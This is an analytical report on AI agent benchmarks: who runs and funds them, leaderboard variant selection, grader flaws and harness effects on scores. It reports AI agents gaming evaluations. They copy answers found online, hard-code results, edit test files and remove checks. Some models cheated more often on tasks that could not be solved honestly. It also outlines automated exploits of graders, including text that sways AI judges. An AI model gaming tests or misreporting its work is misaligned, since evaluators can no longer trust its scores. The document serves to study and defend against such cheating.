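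HAL's solution is a shared code base for evaluation. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an agent's builder needs to supply only one Python function that takes a task and returns a response. The shared code prepares the task, records every call to the model, adds up the cost and grades the result. Builders therefore don't have to write their own grading code, which Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found to be a common source of errors. The team spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, which covered 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service.

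A company selling AI by the token has little reason to advertise some of the results. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason harder did not improve its accuracy. On a web-browsing benchmark called Online Mind2Web, two agents scored about two points apart, but testing one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

The team also looked at how agents got their scores. It used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches run records for behaviour a researcher describes, and checked a sample of the flagged records by hand. On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. On another benchmark, an agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card. That agent scores zero, the same as one that gives up, although the two outcomes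 would be very different for a customer.

The official τ-bench repository included an agent whose instructions contained worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. The HAL team discovered this after paying for the runs and threw the results out. A company that had just earned a high score with that agent would have had less reason to look for such a problem.

HAL publishes its run records in encrypted form, along with a script that decrypts them. This partly addresses the concern that published records leak solutions into training data, because automated scrapers collect only encrypted text, while researchers can run the script to read the records.

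But independent testing lasts only as long as someone is willing to do it. Princeton University's *HAL* team planned in its paper to keep testing new models over the following two years. It skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the test to cost about $20,000. HAL now has 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it studies the reliability of agents. The team declared one benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved with Claude Opus 4.5 after changing the harness and correcting grading errors. That is the newest model among the top entries, so HAL will be little help to someone choosing between the models of late 2026.

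### Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0 of the firm's Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, six of which let the model use tools. It lists each evaluation's number of tasks, number of repeats, type of grader and weight. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks, which each model attempts three times, and counts for 10% of the index.

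Five of the nine evaluations, making up 60% of the index, use private test sets. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from reproducing most of the score. Four evaluations, worth 45% of the index, use a single attempt per task. This is a small problem for a set of 3,000 factual questions and a larger one for AA-Briefcase, which has only 91 office tasks but counts for 15% of the index.

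Epoch AI reports each benchmark separately. It publishes its task definitions, uses the same documented settings for every model and shows a standard error beside the average of repeated runs. For most of its tests, readers who complete a CAPTCHA can open a log of everything the model wrote and how the grader marked it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the logs cover only the public questions. Epoch AI has said it plans to link each result to the exact version of the code, because the code it publishes sometimes differs slightly from the code it ran.

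### Who pays the evaluators

Testing frontier agents is expensive. The 12 GPT-6 Astra results that ARC Prize listed add up to about $359,000 at retail prices, roughly nine times the cost of HAL's original 21,730 runs. The companies that have the most money to spend on AI evaluation, and that can offer free use of their models, are the ones whose models need testing.

ARC Prize accepts donations and free computing from AI companies. Along with the Verified program, it announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. On an older list of donors, the largest stated donation was $100,000 from Google. ARC Prize's policy bars sponsors from seeing secret tasks and from influencing the tests or the design of benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with what its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* offered donors in March 2026. Select donors could join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen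 benchmark criteria", and significant ones might be invited to join the board. ARC Prize may never have given an AI company such a role, but it should withdraw the offer or change the policy.

The Princeton team relies mainly on philanthropic and university money, but OpenAI and Google have provided credits for testing their models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, since 2022. It also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, without saying how much each paid, and discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI stocks. Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. The grants make Epoch AI less likely to depend on any one developer, but readers can't be sure without knowing how much each developer paid.

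The best-known conflict concerned FrontierMath. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems and owns them. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement, and it didn't mention it when announcing the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch AI disclosed the funding around when OpenAI presented its o3 model, but didn't explain who could see the problems until 2025. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions hadn't known that an AI company was involved, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them.

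Epoch AI admitted that it had communicated poorly and promised to disclose funding and data access from the outset. It has kept a notice of OpenAI's access on the benchmark's page. It remained free to test any company's model on the problems and publish the result. None of this suggests that Epoch AI adjusted a score, or that OpenAI trained on the answers. Still, access to the tasks is a more serious conflict of interest than funding, because a sponsor with the answers could raise its score even if the evaluator did everything correctly, while a sponsor's money can raise it only if the evaluator acts improperly.

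### Entering many variants and publishing the best

Even a neutral tester can produce inflated scores if it lets developers choose which results to reveal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Visitors there put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The same problem could arise on any leaderboard for agents that accepts private entries.

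Singh and colleagues collected Chatbot Arena battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Chatbot Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they never released.

The advantage is easy to calculate if the variants are equally good. Suppose each one's score is the same true average plus random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n scores is then expected to exceed the average by σ × d, where

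d = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n − 1) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal curve, Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, and the integral runs over all values of x. For ten variants, d is 1.54. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best variant's expected score is 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points above the average.

| Equal variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
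| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |

A developer whose ten variants would all average 70% over many runs can therefore expect to publish a score of about 72.3%. That could raise the developer several places on a leaderboard where adjacent entries are a point or two apart. Most of this gain comes from the first few variants, so even a limit of five would preserve more than half of it.

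Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the ranking, and they disclosed that their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

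In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena pointed out that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but the result depended on how different they chose to make the simulated variants. Their figures were also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that finding the best of several truly different models is a useful service, that any developer may enter as many variants as the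 system can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

LMArena's main defence is that votes keep arriving after a model's release, and these new votes aren't inflated by the choice of the top-scoring variant. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. This helps, but the old votes still count unless LMArena discards them. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the original advantage would remain, or nearly 7 of the 11 points. A cleaner method would be to pick the winner with one set of votes and score it with another. For agents, the tester could run the chosen variant again and publish only the second result.

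Singh and colleagues would go further and make every score permanent, including those of private variants, and limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a developer had made and adjust for the winner's luck, though it would not remove that luck. ARC Prize warns developers not to use the tests for development, but its policy only partly covers the problem because the 30-day deadline for an unreleased model starts when the model is released. A developer that tested several variants and released one would have no deadline for the others.

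### Keeping the tasks secret

Independent testers rely heavily on held-out sets, because a model can't have memorised an answer that never left the tester's computer. But unless the developer hands over the model, the tester has to send it the questions, usually through the developer's servers. Epoch AI notes that other hosting companies can offer better data security for open models but also introduce more errors, so a tester may have to choose between protecting the questions and getting an accurate score.

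Even questions that only resemble those on a test may help developers raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have climbed the live ranking. But the experiment suggests why a tester should care what developers do with the questions they receive. ARC Prize bars developers from retaining the data, though outsiders can't check whether they comply. It also replaces the benchmark about once a year, a precaution that works even if some developers retain data.

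A holdout can also reveal whether access to the other tasks gave a developer an advantage. It would be suspicious if OpenAI's models did much better on the 250 FrontierMath problems whose solutions the company had than on the 50 whose solutions it lacked. But 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model can solve a quarter of the problems in each group, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50), or 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of up to 13 points could easily be due to chance.

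Keeping test problems secret also makes errors in them harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Outside mathematicians might have caught many of the errors sooner if they had been able to see the problems, but developers could then have trained their models on those problems.

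## The case for tests that are harder to cheat

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passes both. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the do-nothing agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

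Publishing the full record would not correct the 38%, because anyone who regraded the empty runs would get the same number, and so would an independent tester. The score would have complete provenance and be almost perfectly reproducible, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the agent can help a customer.

A weak grader also distorts comparisons between honest and dishonest agents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out on its *Background* page that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. It also cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern continues, a grader that was once good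 enough may become inadequate as agents grow more capable.

The other two proposals are still useful even if tests should be harder to cheat, because people often find a bad grader by reading run records. When users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could look up fixes in a project's history, they used the public logs to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard, though somebody still had to repair the test.

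### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They based their 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the problems they found and on advice from software testing.

Ten items concern task validity, which means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The benchmark's designers should fix the versions of the tools, clear away leftovers from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and show that a solution exists. Another 20 items concern outcome validity, which means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. These items depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches a reply for the right phrase has to handle negation and replies that list every possible answer. If the grader runs tests on code,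 the tests have to cover unusual inputs. The last 13 items concern reporting. Designers should release the data and code, estimate the effect of any flaws they can't remove, and publish statistical uncertainty and baseline scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then measured the effect of some of the flaws.

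| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can replace the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
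| WebArena (web browsing) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The table contains two kinds of numbers. For KernelBench and OSWorld, Zhu and colleagues re-examined the work of real agents. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw, and nobody had shown that a published score was inflated this way.

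The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites through known security holes. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a certain command without checking that the database had executed it, which raised success rates by 32.5 points. For another type, agents passed so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug, and they found that the agents could reach a supposedly forbidden server through an internal network. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

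Designers may not use a checklist even when one exists. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in November 2026. An agent that did nothing earned full marks on 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks examined.

### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Hao Wang, built a program that exploited the graders of eight well-known benchmarks without attempting the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld.

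The team then automated the search for such flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through three steps. The agent maps how the benchmark's code runs and grades a task, looks for known types of flaw, and then writes an exploit and runs it to see what it scores. An exploit counts only if it starts the benchmark in the official way, without altering the test beforehand, and uses only information and actions available to a model during the test.

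BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits scored close to 100% on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to work on all of them. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes, listed here with the usual kind of repair for each.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can alter it | Grade in a separate environment |
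| Answers within reach | The solution is in the agent's files or online | Remove it and restrict internet access |
| Running the agent's code | The grader executes something the agent wrote | Treat the agent's output as data |
| Open to persuasion | Text in the output sways an AI judge | Separate the output from the judge's instructions |
| Weak text matching | A keyword is enough to pass | Try the grader on wrong answers that contain it |
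| Gaps in grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | Check every requirement |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on a test report that the agent can influence | Produce the report outside the agent's reach |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or open internet access | Grant only what the task needs |

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Poor isolation was fairly rare, but it usually exposed every task to cheating. Gaps in grading logic tend to affect a single task. For example, in a data-processing task that Zhang and colleagues audited from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the grader compared totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to.

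Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks by having a coding agent patch each flaw and then running BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. One round of patching more than halved the share of exploitable tasks on only four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. Three rounds cut the share to under 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues concluded that small patches can't fix a benchmark whose basic design lets the agent interfere with the grader.

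Zero here means that BenchJack, which had also guided the repairs, found no more exploits. A different attacker might have found exploits it missed.

### Exploitable tests and exploited scores

One objection is that a flaw in a test doesn't show that any published score benefited from it. The Berkeley exploits came from a program that could study the grader's code and whose only purpose was to beat the grader. An ordinary agent usually can't see that code and is trying to do the task.

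Results for the same benchmarks under other conditions support the objection. BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts but showed them only the task descriptions. The models found exploits for 13 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (15%) and for 323 of 1,968 tasks across five benchmarks.

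That 15% is uncertain. In October, an overlapping team reported a figure of 47 of 89 tasks, or 53%, for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Both papers report exactly 3,632 cheating runs, so the counts probably come from the same runs, assigned to tasks differently. The June count removed duplicates among benchmarks that share tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

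Successful cheating can be much rarer when nobody asks the agents to cheat. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past run records with an AI tool and checked the successful cases by hand. On SWE-bench Verified, where BenchJack could cheat on nearly every task, agents had looked up the fix in 0.1% of runs and gamed the tests in another 0.2%. The rate was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. These rates are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases, and they cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

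Even so, a low average can hide a difference that matters in a ranking. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing checks or writing code to suit the tests. That is 1.0% of the 498 tasks it attempted, enough to change its place on a crowded leaderboard, while the other four models gained nothing this way. The rates were low partly because some defences were already in place. CAISI saw far more attempts than successes. All five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark restores those files before grading, so the edits had no effect.

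Because of this objection, the Berkeley scores can't be used to estimate how inflated published scores are. But it is a poor reason to leave the flaws unfixed, especially since some agents on public leaderboards have copied their answers. A reader who sees only a high score on an exploitable test can't tell how the agent got it.

### Blocking cheats without rejecting honest work

Zhong and colleagues tried to strengthen graders automatically with three AI agents. One attacks the test, another patches the grader, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The patch stays only if the honest attempt still passes. This reduced the success rate of known attacks from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench.

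Zeng and colleagues then moved grading into a separate container, a step that Wang and colleagues had found to be missing. The container receives only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. They ran the attack-and-repair loop on top of this setup and tested the result on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, using models stronger than the one that had made the repairs. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

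| Version of the test | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the model can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Container and repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The separate container accounted for more than half of the reduction in successful attacks by a model that couldn't see the grader. It helped very little against a model that could, and the full repairs still let nearly two-thirds of that model's attacks through. Test designers who publish their grading code should expect the last column to apply to them, since a model can read public code during training or online. Terminal-Bench has adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its own tasks.

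The agent that attempts the task honestly checks that the grader still accepts valid solutions, since a grader that rejected everything would be impossible to cheat. When Zeng and colleagues collected attacks in advance and patched the grader once, without checking whether honest solutions still passed, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 83.0%. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each patch against only one stored solution, and the patches blocked a legitimate way of loading code. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write graders from scratch, and these also tended to reject valid solutions. On Terminal-Bench, even the graders that agreed best with the official ones accepted only 52% of the benchmark's own reference solutions.

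### OpenAI's two audits

Overly strict graders were also the main problem in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks, each checked by at least six software engineers. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to have serious flaws. In 49, the tests required details that the description left open. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. One task was to make a program recognise a certain kind of annotation in Python code, but the tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

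The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not across the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, so they were especially likely to have tests that reject correct work. The audit found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and didn't cover the other 362. Because it started from the model's failures, it was badly suited to finding tests that are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong solutions passing on 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks. Wang and colleagues confuse the two problems when they say OpenAI's audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

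If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left almost no room for improvement. But an agent can pass such a task by reproducing the original fix memorized from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced it.

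SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, came from Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described the audit that led the company to withdraw this recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken, but nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

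Besides strict tests and missing requirements, OpenAI found misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score. With 30% of tasks broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. The top score of 80.3% must therefore include at least ten points from broken tasks, gained through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answer.

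OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result because it competes on these benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in an index run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same week it published the audit.

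There are good reasons to believe the finding despite OpenAI's conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June, before OpenAI's audit appeared, because some models were copying solutions from project histories. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate effort that collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that its own audit flagged 200 tasks, and presents a repaired edition of 642 tasks, each with a strengthened grader. In February, OpenAI had also criticised a benchmark it had helped create. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect which tests a company chooses to audit than what the audit finds, since OpenAI had less reason to look for flaws in a benchmark on which Codex was winning.

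A test that replaces a faulty one can also be faulty. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, which raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in its index. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined, because the designers wrote them by hand to accept any working solution. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, the grader still gave full marks to the reference solution after Zhang and colleagues deleted one block of its changes.

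AI agents now do more of this checking, and their reported success rates can mislead too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a study of AI auditors which found that counting every flagged task as a correct detection can overstate their recall, the share of real defects they find, by up to 54 percentage points. This is because an auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. OpenAI's use of human reviewers alongside its agents was a sensible precaution.

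### CAISI's practices and what they cost

Restrictions that stop cheating can also make a test less like real work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from late 2025, describes how the centre changed its own tests after finding cheating in its records.

Internet access involves the hardest trade-off. Agents used it to find answers, but much more often to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI chose to run coding tests fully offline, but its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved websites. An offline test prevents agents from looking up the fix, but programmers normally have the internet, and an agent that is good at finding and applying documentation gets no credit for it. A list of approved sites is more realistic, though someone has to maintain it and a permitted site may still contain an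 answer.

CAISI also recommends protecting the files that determine the grade, as SWE-bench Verified does when it restores its tests. This reduces realism only slightly, unless the task calls for changing the tests, as ordinary programming often does. Hidden checks can catch an agent that has written code to fit the visible tests, but they have to follow from the task description, or they will create the same unfair failures that OpenAI found. Deleting a project's history removes leaked fixes but also takes away something programmers use to understand old code. Epoch AI deletes only the later history, which avoids most of that loss.

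Writing clear rules takes less work. Under CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench, agents could use only the information and files provided, and would fail if they looked up further details of the vulnerability. That ruled out downloading the target's source code, which a human security researcher would normally do. The new rules allow it, but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attack code. They also require agents to use the vulnerability described, so crashing the server by some other means counts as a failure. CAISI found that better rules reduced false alarms when it searched the records for cheating.

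A long list of rules makes a test less realistic, because customers rarely write one. An agent that behaves well after a warning may behave differently when a customer assumes it won't cheat. CAISI treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate question from whether the test is valid, and an evaluator who cares about both would need to measure each. The rules also need enforcement. CAISI suggests reviewing the records and discarding violations if they are rare, or adding an AI judge that fails them automatically if they are common, although AI judges also make mistakes.

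CAISI wants benchmark designers to document whatever restrictions they choose, so that everyone runs the same test. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their run records. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* later invited comments, until 31 March 2026, on draft guidance for automated benchmarks more generally.

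## Does a score describe the model or the software around it?

An agent's score measures a model and a harness working together, and people who compare models disagree about which harness each one should get. Some would give every model the same minimal harness, so that differences between scores come from the models. Others would test each model with the software its developer built for it, because customers use that software and a poor harness can make a capable model look weak.

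When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unstated rules, it wanted scores to describe the model. The Decoder reported that it gave every model the same instructions and no custom harness, because a harness built for a task adds some of its builders' intelligence to the model's. For example, in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

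OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that a score depends on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI found that after every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text it writes for itself before replying. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

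OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A minimal harness is therefore not neutral, because it can remove something that one company's models were trained to rely on and another's were not.

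ARC Prize's François Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would rule out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

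Chollet's distinction excludes some very large gains. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. Part of that gain came from selective reruns: if a game scored below 80, the team ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

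### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it under two harnesses. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline, and a model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same interface. It supplies the information needed to play, but the model has to decide what to write down for later. One of Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

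| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it did in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Changing the reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by only 3 with the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

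If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, the adapter has none to preserve, so the 61-point improvement there must come mainly from how the adapter handles the conversation. Each score comes from only one run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% means little, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large and too consistent to be chance.

Later models show why the choice matters for a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives December scores under the standard harness for three of them and adapter scores for two of those three. The higher score below for the third model, Claude Fable 5.2, comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score, since it is well above the model's standard score.

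| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic leads in one column and OpenAI in the other. The adapter scores are so close that the benchmark can barely separate the models any more, while the standard scores are 31 points apart. A company that wants an agent for this kind of problem should probably give more weight to the adapter scores and conclude that all three models are good enough. A researcher studying how well models organise their own memory would learn more from the standard scores.

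### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI produced Astra's score with its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't mention that Sol's score came from the standard harness, which OpenAI had argued five weeks earlier badly understated what Sol could do.

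Under the standard harness, the new model improved the score by about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many readers, including journalists, naturally credited the whole 92-point improvement to the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. The 55-point improvement is still very large, so OpenAI had a strong result to report without combining the effects of the model and the harness.

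The harness also affects the comparison with people. ARC Prize reported that Astra, in the maximum-effort run with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement quotes ARC Prize's president on this result. For a different harness that let Astra write and run code, ARC Prize warned that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both harnesses, one to compare models under the same conditions and the other to show how well a model performs with the memory features designed for it. This is the right policy, but the label needs to appear wherever the score does. ARC Prize's own summary table puts GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in a single column, which could lead readers to make the same mistaken comparison.

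### When the harness makes the decisions

Astra's adapter helped it remember, but the model still chose every move. Some harnesses do much more of the task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark has an agent collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. The agent must retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the remaining records.

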